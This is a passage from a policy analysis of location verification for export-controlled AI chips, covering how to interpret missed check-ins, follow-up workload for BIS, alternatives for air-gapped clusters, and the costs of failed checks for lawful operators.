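The answer depends on how common each cause is. Suppose a verifier watches 100,000 chips, and that 1,000 of them are diverted in a year and never check in again. Some honest chips will fail for good. In the study of 1,056 GPUs at a US supercomputing centre mentioned earlier, about 0.45% needed replacement each year. At that rate, 100,000 chips produce about 450 permanent silences a year from failure, and the share of permanent silences that are diversions is

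1,000 / (1,000 + 450) = 69%

Bayes' rule gives the same answer in a form that is easier to adapt. Before the silence, the odds that a given chip would be diverted that year were 1 to 99. In this example, a diverted chip is certain to go silent, while one that is not diverted has a 0.45% chance of doing so, so silence is about 222 times as likely if the chip is diverted. Multiplying the prior odds by 222 gives odds of about 2.2 to 1, or a 69% probability that the silent chip was diverted.

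The assumption of 1,000 diversions strongly affects the result. The share would be 18% with 100 diversions and 92% with 5,000.

Published estimates of smuggling don't settle which of these is realistic. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had sent China the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000, so more than half of the median estimate is inferred. The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026) quotes an Nvidia spokesperson playing the problem down, saying that the diversion found in recent court cases was "less than one half of one percent", but the article doesn't specify what the percentage refers to. If it means half a percent of the chips on the verifier's list, the share would be about 53%, though court cases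 leave out any diversion that investigators have missed.

The calculation requires the rate of diversion among chips that have already checked in, which neither figure measures. The known smuggling cases mostly involve new servers that never reached a working data centre. If that pattern is typical, the rate among installed chips could be well below 1%, and an ordinary silence would have an innocent explanation more often than the example suggests. The rate also varies between customers, so a verifier should assume a lower starting probability of diversion for a large cloud company with a long record than for a recently founded trading firm.

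The 0.45% failure rate is also uncertain, because it amounts to only about five replacements a year among 1,056 chips, and other sites run their chips hotter or under heavier loads. Doubling the rate would lower the share from 69% to 53%, and halving the rate would raise the share to 82%.

### Temporary outages and missing paperwork

The 69% figure applies only to chips that never come back online. When a chip first misses a check-in, the verifier can't tell whether the outage is temporary.

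No published rate exists for missed location check-ins. The nearest evidence is Meta's count of 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on about 16,000 GPUs, which scales to roughly 17,700 a year for 100,000 chips. This count is a poor substitute because an interrupted training job doesn't necessarily silence a chip, and a network fault at a single site could silence thousands. The table uses the scaled figure as a high case and the earlier assumption of one innocent silence per 1,000 chips a month as a low case. Each row assumes 1,000 diversions.

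| Lawful silences counted | Number a year | Share of all silences that are diversions |
|---|---|---|
| Failures only | 450 | 69% |
| Failures and 1,200 temporary outages | 1,650 | 38% |
| Failures and 17,700 temporary outages | 18,150 | 5% |
| The same, after a grace period that outlasts 95% of the outages | 1,335 | 43% |
| Failures and 1,000 unreported retirements | 1,450 | 41% |

A grace period therefore spares honest operators a penalty and also makes alerts more reliable. In the high case, waiting raises the share of alerts that are real from one in 20 to more than two in five. But it also gives an evader more time, so a verifier might ask the operator for an explanation at the first missed check-in and decide later whether to visit.

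Retirements could eventually matter more than failures. If chips last five years, an established fleet of 100,000 retires about 20,000 a year. If owners reported none of these retirements, diversions would make up less than 5% of permanent silences. The last row of the table assumes that owners report 95% of them. New fleets have few retirements, so the problem would grow as the first generation of registered chips wore out. Without a duty to report disposals, the verifier would struggle to learn anything from an old chip's silence.

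An evader can falsely report that a chip has failed. An operator who reports a failure should be able to produce the chip, which someone who has sold it can't do. But a dead chip can't sign a challenge to prove its identity, and the replicas in the Super Micro case allegedly carried copied serial numbers, so a replica might pass as the failed chip. The total number of failure reports is more useful than any single report. An operator with 1,000 chips would expect four or five failures a year. If it also secretly sold ten working chips and reported them as broken, it would report 14 or 15. If failures are independent, the chance of 14 or more in an honest year is about one in 4,000. A bad batch of chips or a cooling accident could also cause that many failures, but either should leave a repair record.

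### When a whole site goes silent

If 1,000 chips stop answering on the same afternoon, the verifier can discard independent hardware failures as an explanation. This doesn't make diversion the likely cause, because a cut cable or a power failure is far more common than the theft of a data centre's entire contents.

The length of a site-wide silence helps distinguish diversion from an innocent outage. Suppose the 100,000 chips are spread over 100 sites of 1,000 chips each, and the year's 1,000 diverted chips all come from one site whose operator removes every chip. Suppose also that the sites have a combined 200 innocent site-wide outages a year, of which 1% last more than a week and 0.1% more than 30 days. These rates are invented for illustration. Soon after a site goes silent, the chance of diversion is 1 in 201, or 0.5%. Only two innocent outages a year last more than a week, so after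 a week of silence the chance rises to 33%. After 30 days it is 83%, which is higher than for a single chip that appears to have gone silent permanently.

During those 30 days, the verifier can ask the site's internet provider whether the line is down, or check whether other computers in the building still respond. If the building is online and only the export-controlled chips are silent, a cut cable is no longer a good explanation.

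However, a lawful move, such as one forced by the end of Megaspeed's data-centre contract in Malaysia, would look much the same. If operators moved or closed one site in 100 each year without telling the verifier, the 83% would fall to about 45%. Advance notice of moves would reverse most of that drop.

In this example, the 450 failed chips are scattered across the 100 sites, while the 1,000 diverted chips all come from one. A verifier who applied the average 69% probability of diversion to every silent chip would greatly overestimate the risk at the other 99 sites. Grouping silent chips by site takes little effort and gives much more accurate estimates from the same data.

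### Ships that switch off their transponders

No one has published data on how chip owners behave when a missed check-in matters to them, but researchers can observe how ship crews behave when they are tracked. Many vessels carry a transponder that broadcasts their identity and position through the automatic identification system (AIS), and the crew can turn it off. AIS was created to avoid collisions, and authorities now also use it to look for illegal fishing.

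*Hot Spots of Unseen Fishing Vessels* (Welch et al., Science Advances, 2022) tried to separate deliberate switch-offs from poor reception. It examined fishing vessels' AIS records from 2017 to 2019 for gaps of at least 12 hours that began more than 50 nautical miles from shore, in conditions where satellites should have picked up the signal. It found more than 55,000 suspected cases, which hid over 4.9 million hours of activity, or up to 6% of the total. That is an average of about 90 hours per case.

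The gaps clustered beside the national waters of Argentina and West African countries, and in the Northwest Pacific, all areas with known concerns about illegal fishing. Switch-offs were also more common near places where ships transfer their catch at sea. The study linked some of them to unauthorised fishing and transfers, and others to crews hiding from pirates or concealing a good fishing ground from competitors.

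The first lesson for chips is that some operators will go silent when they gain from it and the penalty is uncertain. The second is that a gap is more informative when the verifier knows what is normal. The researchers first worked out where reception was normally good, and a verifier could similarly record each site's usual outages. A data centre that has answered every challenge for a year should attract more attention when it stops than one with a bad line. A silence just after a change of ownership is also more suspicious than one during a storm.

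The 6% figure doesn't apply to chips. It measures hours of vessel activity, and the study inferred intent from patterns without confirming what each crew was doing. A ship also has to return to port eventually, and its transponder usually resumes within days, so investigators can compare its positions before and after the gap, whereas a diverted chip may never reconnect. Radar and satellite images can reveal a ship whose transponder is off, but they can't detect a GPU inside a building. However, a chip in a data centre has a fixed address and a wired connection, so a long silence is more unusual than it would be for a trawler at sea.

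### The unplugging objection

Critics of location checks argue that smugglers will take the chips offline. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues more broadly that tracking doesn't match the technical realities of how chips are built, deployed and moved. If the point of a check-in is to find a smuggled chip in China, the first objection is hard to answer, because anyone able to smuggle a server can also keep it disconnected from the network.

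Supporters reply that an unplugged chip is itself a lead. The verifier looks up the chip's serial number, finds the last known owner and asks to see the chip. Feldgoise similarly says that location checks generate leads for investigators and force smugglers to spend money on evasion. He tells Tavenner that complete prevention would be impossible and that enforcement broadly aims to disrupt large smuggling rings to reduce future diversion.

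To get a reply about a silent chip, a verifier needs a current record of who owns it. CNAS (2025) recommends that BIS require notification of exports, re-exports and changes of ownership, which would supply that record. It also recommends software that lets owners prove their chips are not in China. An honest owner could then answer a query by reconnecting the chip, and a refusal would be more informative than the original silence.

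#### Can BIS follow up?

BIS has to follow up these leads with phone calls and visits. In the high case above, 100,000 chips produce about 19,000 silences a year, including the diversions. Following up all of them at an hour each would occupy ten or eleven full-time staff. If BIS waited until the grace period ended, about 2,300 would remain, which is a little over one person's work. If each visit takes 80 hours of staff time, including travel, a separate visit for each remaining silence would need about 100 people, while visiting each of the 100 sites once would need four or five.

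The workload is therefore manageable for a fleet of this size if someone filters the alerts and groups them by site. It would be ten times larger for a million chips, and BIS has other work. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* reports that Congress raised the bureau's budget by 23% for fiscal 2026, with several million dollars set aside for semiconductor enforcement, but hiring and training inspectors takes time. CSET's *Trump's AI Chip Export Push Stymied by Bureaucratic Bottleneck* (2026) summarises an April 2026 Bloomberg article on how staff shortages and licensing bottlenecks at BIS could slow chip exports.

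November's new licence requirements for chips going to Southeast Asia and Brazil will probably add to the workload. In ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand*, former White House official Chris McGuire says that Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia were all among the world's eight largest importers of AI chips relative to the size of their economies. The requirements should also make silent chips easier to follow up, since a licence application names a buyer and a destination. If a customer ignores its questions, BIS could refuse the next licence without sending anyone abroad.

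Private auditors could do much of the first sorting, though Avellar and Grunewald note that no system for accrediting them exists yet. CSET's researchers compared costs in more than 10 million simulated scenarios and found that physical inspections never caught more diverted chips per dollar than ping-based checks. They conclude that the best approach would probably combine pings with a small number of inspections. This makes sense only if the pings produce a short list to inspect, so the share of false alerts matters a great deal.

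#### Shell companies

The last known owner may be a shell company that dissolved before the first check-in was due, in which case an inspector would find an empty office. Even if the company still operates, its owners may be hard to identify. C4ADS (2026) describes Megaspeed's ownership as a web whose ultimate beneficiaries may have ties to China.

In this case, investigators have to trace the chips back up the supply chain to whoever sold them to the shell company. They can look for a distributor whose customers keep vanishing, and that distributor usually wants to keep buying from Nvidia. AI Frontiers cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, went to Russia over six months through an Indian pharmaceutical company. If the chips shipped at a steady pace, and the seller had stopped supplying them as soon as the first batch missed the 60-day activation deadline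 described earlier, about two-thirds of them would have been held back. But a pharmaceutical company buying thousands of AI chips should have raised questions before any of them shipped. And if a smuggler buys all the chips in one order, through a company created for the purpose, there is no later shipment to stop.

#### Chips already out of reach

An accurate inference can support a prosecution or a refusal to sell, though it won't bring back a chip that is already in China. Those consequences matter to people who live or trade where US law can reach them, but much less to a buyer in China who already has the hardware. Feldgoise expects the extra cost and risk to deter some smuggling, but calls the exact amount "unknowable".

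A verifier may occasionally find a silent chip by other means. In October 2026 the security firm Lava reported 4,724 Nvidia GPUs on Chinese internet addresses, including 32 B300s, according to The Vanguard USA. Their owners had left a monitoring tool open to the public, and it disclosed each chip's model and unique identifier. If one of those identifiers matched a chip that had stopped checking in from Malaysia, that would be much stronger evidence of diversion than silence alone. Lava cautions that traffic can pass through China while the hardware is elsewhere, and that its findings don't establish an export violation. The method also works only if someone reconnects the chip to the internet and carelessly leaves such a tool exposed.

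## Air-gapped clusters, lawful and unlawful

Intelligence agencies, armed forces and weapons laboratories keep computers off the internet to protect the information on them. A scheme built on network check-ins has to give such sites another way to show where their chips are. If it just exempts them, evaders can claim that their chips are also meant to be offline.

### What counts as an air gap

An air-gapped cluster has no wired or wireless network connection to the outside. Its chips can exchange data with each other, but people have to physically carry data in or out, usually on a disk.

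Unlike an air-gapped cluster, a firewalled network has a connection, and its owner can add a rule that admits the verifier's challenges, so a firewall does not justify an exemption. A cluster that connects only occasionally, such as one on a ship, can check in whenever it is online, but it needs a long enough check-in interval.

One-way links are harder to accommodate. A data diode is a device that physically limits data to one direction, letting software updates in or logs out. A timed check-in needs a challenge to go in and a reply to come out, so a chip behind a single diode can't complete one.

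Industry critics tend not to distinguish between these cases. The trade group TechNet, which has criticised the Chip Security Act, argues that data centres "frequently operate in secure or air-gapped environments with limited connectivity by design". The objection has force for air-gapped sites but much less for sites that are merely secure.

An air-gapped network can also span several sites, as classified government networks often do. If the government agreed to host a landmark server at one site, the server could time replies from chips at another. Encryption equipment along the line would add delay and loosen the distance bound.

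### Who runs disconnected clusters

The best-known examples are American. Amazon opened a cloud region for top-secret government work in 2014, and in 2024 Microsoft gave US intelligence agencies access to GPT-4 on a cloud isolated from the internet. The El Capitan supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory uses more than 40,000 AMD accelerators for classified work on the US nuclear stockpile.

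Export check-ins would not affect any of these American sites. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which contains a revised text of the Chip Security Act, specifies that nothing in the Act directs Commerce to apply the requirements to chips in the United States. The sites therefore show that serious users want isolation, but not how many exported chips would need special treatment.

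There is demand for air-gapped systems abroad too. Google sells an air-gapped version of its Distributed Cloud that never has to connect to Google or the internet. NATO's communications agency and the British Ministry of Defence signed contracts for it in 2025. Microsoft offers a disconnected mode for Azure Local, its system for running cloud software on a customer's premises.

Nobody seems to have published a count of air-gapped AI clusters outside the United States, or of the chips in them. TechNet says "frequently" without giving a number, and the bill's supporters don't give one either. The Center for AI Safety's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* argues only that the option of periodic audits would protect air-gapped data centres.

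Air-gapped sites are probably a small minority of overseas customers, because a company that rents out chips over the internet can't be air-gapped. That rules out nearly all the neoclouds subject to Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence requirement. An easy first test for the verifier is whether a site advertises cloud rentals, because a site that does can't credibly claim an exemption.

### Licences and attestation without the internet

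Disconnected sites already license software by carrying files to and from an online computer. Under Nvidia's documented procedure for a disconnected virtual GPU licence server, an administrator exports a registration file from the server, uploads it to Nvidia's licensing website from another computer and downloads a licence file tied to that server. Someone then carries the licence back and installs it. The server checks Nvidia's signature with a public key it already holds, so it can detect a forged licence without going online.

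Attestation can work in a similar way. To check a chip's signed measurements, a site needs the manufacturer's root certificate, reference values for approved firmware and a list of certificates the manufacturer has withdrawn. Nvidia's verification software can run on the customer's own machine, but by default it fetches the reference values and certificate status from Nvidia's online services, so a disconnected site has to bring in copies. If the site updated its list of withdrawn certificates every three months, it could keep accepting a compromised chip for up to three months after Nvidia withdrew the chip's certificate.

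A local check like this satisfies the site's owner, but an export-control verifier would want its own evidence. A file carried by hand can supply part of it. Suppose an auditor puts a fresh random number on a disk on Monday morning and receives the chips' signed replies on Thursday morning. Valid signatures prove that those particular chips were working at some time during the three days, because neither a replica nor a scrapped chip could have produced them.

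### Why a carried file can't show where a chip is

The same exchange is useless for measuring distance. At 100 km per millisecond, a three-day deadline would allow the chip to be up to 26 billion kilometres away. A shorter deadline would barely help, because someone could send the file part of the way over the internet. Even with a one-hour deadline, the chip could be on another continent.

Having the chip sign its own timing doesn't solve the problem. CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag*, relaying The Register, reports that the readings Fleet Intelligence signs and sends to Nvidia include network delay. If someone carried such a reading out on a disk, the signature would show only that nobody had altered it since the chip signed it, not that it was accurate. In an ordinary check-in, the landmark server does the timing, and the verifier trusts the result because it trusts that server.

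A file carried out of the site can still contain a timing if a device that the verifier trusts measured it there. The verifier then needs to know whether the device is still where they put it.

### The exemption problem

Suppose exporters have supplied 1,000 sites abroad, of which ten belong to evaders and 20 really need to be disconnected. If an exemption takes no effort to claim, all ten evaders will claim it along with the 20 that need it, and so might 70 other honest operators who want to avoid check-ins. The exempt group would then contain 100 sites, and evaders would run 10% of them, compared with 1% of all sites. The verifier would still receive check-ins from the other 900 sites, but evaders would run none of them. These numbers are invented, but evaders would gather in the exempt group whatever the numbers, as long as the exemption was easy to claim and nobody tested the claims.

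An evader who wants to train models loses little by staying offline, because training data and finished weights can be moved on hard drives. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 15 trillion tokens, or short pieces of text. At roughly four bytes each, that is 60 terabytes, which three large hard drives could hold. The finished weights take up about 810 gigabytes, at two bytes for each of the 405 billion parameters, and would fit on one portable drive.

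People already carry training data this way. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that four engineers had flown from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, to train a model on rented servers with Nvidia chips and take the results home. The chips stayed in Malaysia, so a location check would have found nothing wrong.

In November 2026 BIS announced a rule against remote access to advanced chips through overseas data centres, according to NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026). An air-gapped cluster has no remote users, so the rule would not stop customers who brought their data in person. Selling AI services from such a cluster is much harder, because every request and answer has to cross the air gap. An evader could avoid this problem by training a model offline and running it somewhere else.

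A false claim of isolation can hide the removal of chips or the identity of whoever is using the chips that remain. Inspectors can discover a removal by counting chips at a declared site, but to find a forbidden user they would also have to examine who has access and what the machines are doing. Neither kind of inspection would find smuggled chips in an undeclared data centre. Baker and colleagues treat the search for hidden data centres as a separate task. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes concentrating on tracking chips through the supply chain, partly because covert data centres may be hard to detect.

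Avellar and Grunewald point out that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) relied heavily on inspections of particular facilities before the 1990s, which contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme. A verifier that relied only on audits of declared air-gapped clusters could miss secret ones in the same way.

### What could replace the timed check-in

A site that can't check in could keep its export authorisation by accepting another form of verification. The table compares the main options for a site with 4,000 chips.

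| Method | Plausible interval | Cost | Intrusion | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-site audit | 2–6 months | 80 staff hours a visit | High | The operator can prepare if warned |
| Supervised video | 1 month | 4 staff hours a session | Moderate | Staged or synthetic footage |
| Random return of named chips | 5 chips a month, each due in 24–48 hours | Shipping, handling and idle chips | Moderate, but hardware leaves the site | Small samples |
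| Certification by the operator | 6 months | A stock count | Low | Relies on the operator's honesty |
| Landmark server inside the site | Hourly timing, monthly collection | A server and visits to check its seals | Moderate to high | Someone may move or tamper with the server |

Avellar and Grunewald suggest the 24–48 hour interval, and the six-month interval for certification comes from an existing BIS programme. The other intervals and the staff hours are assumptions.

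Researchers disagree about which methods are good enough. Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspections and random returns as highly effective and video as moderately effective, based on their own judgement rather than tests. CSET's researchers are stricter. Feldgoise tells Tavenner that a method must be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and that only physical inspections and pings currently qualify. They consider mail-in and video inspections insufficiently secure. Since nobody can ping an air-gapped site from outside, CSET's criteria would leave only physical inspections.

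#### On-site audits

In Avellar and Grunewald's procedure, the operator first submits its export licence, a list of serial numbers and a map of the racks. Inspectors then choose chips at random, compare their serial numbers with the records, look for signs of tampering and test that the equipment works. For stronger proof, a powered-on chip can attest to its identity. This works offline because an inspector can bring the challenge and the manufacturer's certificates on a laptop.

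Inspectors need to know which chips should be at a site. Avellar and Grunewald note that BIS's records show cumulative shipments, which may differ from a site's current stock, and that ordinary record-keeping rules don't require an inventory log. Data centres in BIS's Validated End User programme must keep one and report every six months. Requiring the same of operators who want to keep a site offline would be a sensible minimum.

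Audits on fixed dates would be much weaker than frequent check-ins. If moving a cluster takes 19 to 62 days each way, as estimated earlier, an operator with six months between audits could run it elsewhere for 58 to 144 days and have it back in time. Two visits a year at random times would have a 39% chance of catching a 90-day absence, and six would have a 77% chance. Random visits work only if the operator gets too little notice to bring the chips back.

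A verifier would need five or six full-time staff to visit each of the 20 sites that need isolation six times a year, at 80 hours a visit. If all 100 sites in the example claimed the exemption, it would need about 27. The verifier therefore has a practical reason, as well as a security one, to make operators justify the air gap before it accepts audits in place of check-ins.

The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that denies wrongdoing, suggests that site visits can produce results. US authorities opened a criminal investigation in 2025 after an on-site check at the company and an interview with its then chief executive, according to a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice Departments quoted by NPR. Commerce had been looking into the company since 2024, after the department's monitoring identified suspicious activity. The inspectors therefore had a lead, which a routine audit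 of an air-gapped site would usually lack.

#### Supervised video

A video walkthrough takes far less staff time than a visit. If each session takes four hours, a year of monthly sessions takes 48 hours, compared with 80 for one visit. The auditor tells staff where to point the camera, asks them to open particular racks and has them hold up a code to show that the feed is live. Avellar and Grunewald would also have the camera sign its footage, but they still consider real-time deepfakes a significant threat.

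Live video needs an outside connection. The camera could use a separate line that never touches the cluster, which would technically preserve the air gap, but the security staff of a classified site would probably refuse. Recording the video and taking it off the site afterwards would protect the network, but the auditor could not make unexpected requests during filming.

Fixed cameras may suit such sites better. Avellar and Grunewald cite IAEA cameras in tamper-indicating containers and the remote-controlled cameras that UN inspectors installed at missile-engine test stands in Iraq. Permanent cameras on a data centre's racks and exits could record any large removal, and inspectors could collect the footage on their next visit. The verifier wouldn't learn of the removal until then, but an operator could no longer take chips away and bring them back unnoticed.

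#### Random returns

A random return request requires the owner to ship a named chip to a US office at short notice. This avoids the problem with carried files because freight is much slower than data. Avellar and Grunewald would require an established courier so that the owner can't easily disguise where the parcel started. A 24-hour deadline is more convincing than a 48-hour one because a single chip can travel on a passenger flight. Because labels are easy to copy, the receiving office would need a test machine to power the chip and check its signature.

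Avellar and Grunewald argue that returning chips on request would add little to the work data centres already do when they replace failed chips. That depends on how many chips are requested. At their replacement rate of 0.45% a year, a site with 4,000 chips replaces about 18 a year. Requesting 60 chips a year would give a 95% chance of discovering a 5% diversion, but staff would have to remove about 78 chips instead of 18. Requesting two a year would add negligible work but give only a 10% chance of discovering the same diversion. The chance would rise to 75% if half the chips were gone, so a small return programme is useful mainly against wholesale removal.

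The idle time costs the operator little, about $20,000 a year if each of the 60 chips is away for a week and would otherwise earn $2 an hour. Newer hardware could raise the figure. In Nvidia's rack-scale Blackwell systems, four GPUs share a liquid-cooled tray, so a request for one chip might put four out of service. A classified site may also refuse to release hardware that has handled secrets, in which case an inspector would have to examine the chip on site.

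#### Certification by the operator

The least demanding substitute is a signed statement that every chip is accounted for. A July 2025 draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) would have accepted periodic certifications from a company headquartered in the United States, or from its subsidiaries, if the company operated the chips and kept continuous and secure control of them. Huizenga's 2026 text also requires the company to control repair and disposal. Without that requirement, an operator could lose track of chips it had sent away as broken.

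The 2026 text also lets Commerce accept statements from any other entity it considers reliable. The continuous-control condition mentions only US-headquartered companies and their subsidiaries, so it isn't clear that a foreign operator would have to meet it. Neither version defines "periodic".

Certification suits an American cloud company that uses its own staff to run an isolated data centre for a foreign customer. If the customer's staff take over after installation, the company no longer has the control it would be certifying. People at a company based in the United States may also be dishonest, as the charges against Super Micro's co-founder illustrate, if they are true. Certification therefore looks more useful for covering the months between audits than for replacing audits.

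#### A landmark server inside the site

The verifier could instead install its own landmark server in the data centre. The server would time the chips' replies over the internal network, and someone would take its signed log out of the building each month. A round trip of 2 milliseconds would mean the chip was at most 200 km from the server, which is precise enough to distinguish Malaysia from China.

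The log would give the verifier a location history it would otherwise lack for a disconnected cluster. If the server sent challenges every hour, a ten-day absence would leave a gap of about 240 missed replies, even if the chip was back before anyone collected the log. The verifier might not see the gap for a month, so the log would be better at exposing temporary absences than at stopping a permanent removal.

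But the timings show only that the chips are near the server. An operator who moved the server and the cluster together to another country would still produce a perfect log. Avellar and Grunewald warn that anyone who gains control of a landmark server can falsify its measurements, and here the server would sit in the operator's own building, so the verifier would have to seal it in place and inspect the seals. This arrangement extends published ideas and is not a tested product. It would reduce the number of visits but not eliminate them.

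### Objections from host governments

A defence ministry that isolates a cluster to keep foreigners out will not readily admit US inspectors. A visit could reveal how many chips the ministry has, how they get their power and perhaps even that the site exists. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, remote location checks have the advantage that they need no physical access and may reveal only a chip's general location. An air gap rules out those checks, so the most secretive sites would have to accept physical inspections, which are more intrusive.

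In response to fears of surveillance, the Center for AI Safety says that companies, not government agencies, would receive the location data, and would notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. This may reassure commercial data centre operators, but it is less likely to reassure a foreign ministry that doesn't want an American company to have the data either.

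Some changes would make an audit less revealing. An accredited auditor from the host country with the necessary security clearance could report only whether the sampled chips were present. Inspectors could instead name the chips they wanted to check and wait near the entrance while staff brought them out within an hour or two. The inspectors would never see the racks, and meeting the short deadline would still show that the chips were nearby. The operator would have to interrupt work to remove the chips, so the sample would have to be small.

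If a site refused every option, BIS could deny its next licence without proving diversion. Baker and colleagues note that a verification regime can either presume that a party who won't cooperate is in violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation, or treat the refusal itself as a violation. A presumption of smuggling would be hard to justify for an ally's defence ministry, because secrecy is a far more likely motive for refusing.

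Pressure could also drive buyers away. TechNet warns that policies that seem to undermine digital sovereignty may lead governments to exclude American suppliers, and ITI argues in *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* that a tracking mandate would suggest growing US government control over American AI technology. Both groups represent companies that want to keep selling abroad. Their warning is more plausible for governments buying classified systems than for most customers, since those governments care most about foreign control. Buyers are also less likely to leave while American chips remain well ahead of the alternatives.

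Huizenga's text has no clause on air-gapped sites, but it would let Commerce vary the requirements by region and by party, and would direct it to propose how the rules should work in countries with data-localisation or privacy laws. Under the provision for reliable entities, Commerce could accept an allied ministry's own certification while requiring unannounced audits of a new company in a country that smugglers often use. Tying any such concession to named sites and serial numbers would be safer than granting it to a whole country, because a private operator could claim a country-wide exemption that Commerce had meant for its government.

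## What frequent checks cost lawful operators

Most lawful data centres are online, so they could check in as often as a verifier required. Each check costs so little that running checks more often adds almost nothing to an operator's costs. Failing a check can be expensive, mainly if the chip stops working as a result.

### Running the checks

Avellar and Grunewald estimate that a delay-based scheme would cost under $1 million for firmware, plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for landmark servers. According to Transformer, the server figure assumes 100 to 500 new servers at roughly $25,000 a year each. Both sources attribute the numbers to IAPS, but the IAPS paper's summary puts the total cost over several years at under $1 million. A hundred servers at $25,000 a year each would exceed that within five months. The higher estimate is safer for planning, although nobody has published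 the actual costs of a working network.

Even the top of the range, $12.5 million a year, comes to only $12.50 per chip across a million chips. By comparison, an H100 rented out continuously at $2 an hour earns about $17,500 a year.

The number of servers needed depends much more on where the chips are than on how often they check in. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* describes a chip sending a ping to a dozen or more servers. If a million chips each pinged 12 servers every hour, each of 100 servers would handle about 33 exchanges a second, a light load for an ordinary machine. If each exchange used 10 kilobytes, a site with 4,000 chips would need about one megabit a second of bandwidth, less than a video call.

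The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* objects that location mechanisms would require extra components, use more power and slow the chips down. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* replies that ping-based checks need only a software update and would run separately from the chip's workload, much as temperature monitoring does. The objection therefore applies more to hardware designs than to software ones.

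If an hourly check paused a chip for one second, a chip working alone would lose only 0.03% of its time. But in a training run where 10,000 chips exchange results every five seconds, nearly every exchange would have to wait for a paused chip, and the run could slow by about a sixth. Running the protocol on the host machine's ordinary processor, as IAPS expects for most AI chips, should avoid this delay.

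Operators would also have to set up the checks at each site, which includes reviewing the software, changing the firewall and testing the connection. IAPS notes that either the chip or the landmark server could start the exchange. If the chip's side starts it, the operator only has to allow outgoing connections, which security teams usually accept more readily than incoming ones.

Suppose setup takes 40 hours and upkeep takes two hours a month, at $100 an hour. The first year then costs $6,400, or $1.60 per chip at a site with 4,000 chips. A university department with 16 chips would pay $400 per chip for the same work. These are assumed figures, but any fixed cost per site will be higher per chip for small operators.

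The government's costs look modest too. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the bill would cost BIS $12 million from 2026 to 2031, to pay for the equivalent of ten extra staff at an average of $240,000 a year each. They would finalise regulations, process licence applications, identify unlicensed exporters and prepare reports. The duties it lists don't include inspecting data centres abroad.

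The same estimate puts the cost of the bill's private-sector mandate below a legal threshold of $214 million a year. The mandate covers only companies that don't need an export licence and would have to give Commerce information on request. Conditions attached to a licence don't legally count as mandates, so the estimate leaves out whatever exporters would spend on location checks, and industry's total spending on check-ins could exceed the threshold.

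### When an honest chip fails

A missed check interrupts an honest operator's work only if it locks the chip. The loss then depends on how many other chips can't keep working without it.

Suppose each chip has a one in 100,000 chance per month of locking by mistake, and a training job needs 10,000 chips at once. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of them stops the job in a given month is

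1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 = 9.5%

At $2 an hour per H100, the idle 10,000-chip cluster loses $20,000 an hour. If the operator can bring in a spare chip and restart within an hour, the expected loss from one stop every ten months is only about $2,000 a month. At the rate Meta reported for Llama 3, a job on that many chips would already have about 145 unexpected interruptions a month from ordinary faults, so the operator would hardly notice the extra stop.

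The result is much worse if the one-in-100,000 chance of failure applies to every renewal, because a chip that renews more often has more chances to fail. The table shows the effect over 30 days for the same 10,000-chip job, assuming each failure loses one hour.

| Renewal | Expected false stops | Chance of at least one | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 0.1 | 9.5% | $2,000 |
| Weekly | 0.4 | 35% | $8,600 |
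| Daily | 3 | 95% | $60,000 |
| Hourly | 72 | Nearly 100% | $1.4 million |

If each chip gets one attempt at each renewal and locks if that attempt fails, as the table assumes, hourly renewals would cost the operator a tenth of the cluster's rental value. A chip that could retry several times before its permission ran out would almost never lock because of a dropped message.

Retries don't help if the verifier's own server is down. The failures are then no longer independent, so the risk can't be estimated by multiplying the odds for single chips. Suppose the server fails for 12 hours, and each chip renews its permission only at the moment it expires. If permissions last one day and expire at evenly spread times, half of the chips will lock. If they last 30 days, only 1.7% will, but in a cluster of 10,000 that is about 167 chips, enough to stop a job that needs them all.

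Renewing early solves most of this problem. A chip that renews its permission every day, for a week each time, has at least six days left when an outage begins. It can therefore check in often and still run reliably, as long as it doesn't depend on the latest check-in to keep working. However, an evader who disconnects the chip also gets those extra days.

If every permission expired during a failure, the 10,000-chip cluster would lose $480,000 worth of computing a day. A million chips would lose $2 million worth an hour. Within about six hours, that loss would exceed the highest estimate of the annual cost of landmark servers. An operator would want its contract to specify who pays for such losses.

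### When licences and certificates disabled working systems

No AI chip has been locked out in this way, but date checks and authorisation servers have disabled other infrastructure whose owners had done nothing wrong.

On 12 August 2008, VMware customers with valid licences found that servers running a recent update of the company's ESX software could no longer start virtual machines or move them between servers. VMware had accidentally left an expiry date from a test version in the final release. It issued a fix within about a day, and virtual machines that were already running carried on, which limited the damage. A similar fault would be more disruptive for one of Petrie's chips, because the chip halts as soon as it has no valid allowance left.

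A larger failure came on 6 December 2018, when mobile networks using software from the Swedish supplier Ericsson went down in several countries. In its initial analysis, Ericsson blamed an expired certificate in the software. About 30 million SoftBank lines in Japan lost service for roughly four and a half hours, and up to 32 million people who relied on the O2 network in Britain had no mobile data for most of a day. The two networks had different owners but shared a supplier, and therefore an expiry date. AI chips from one manufacturer could also share an expiry date.

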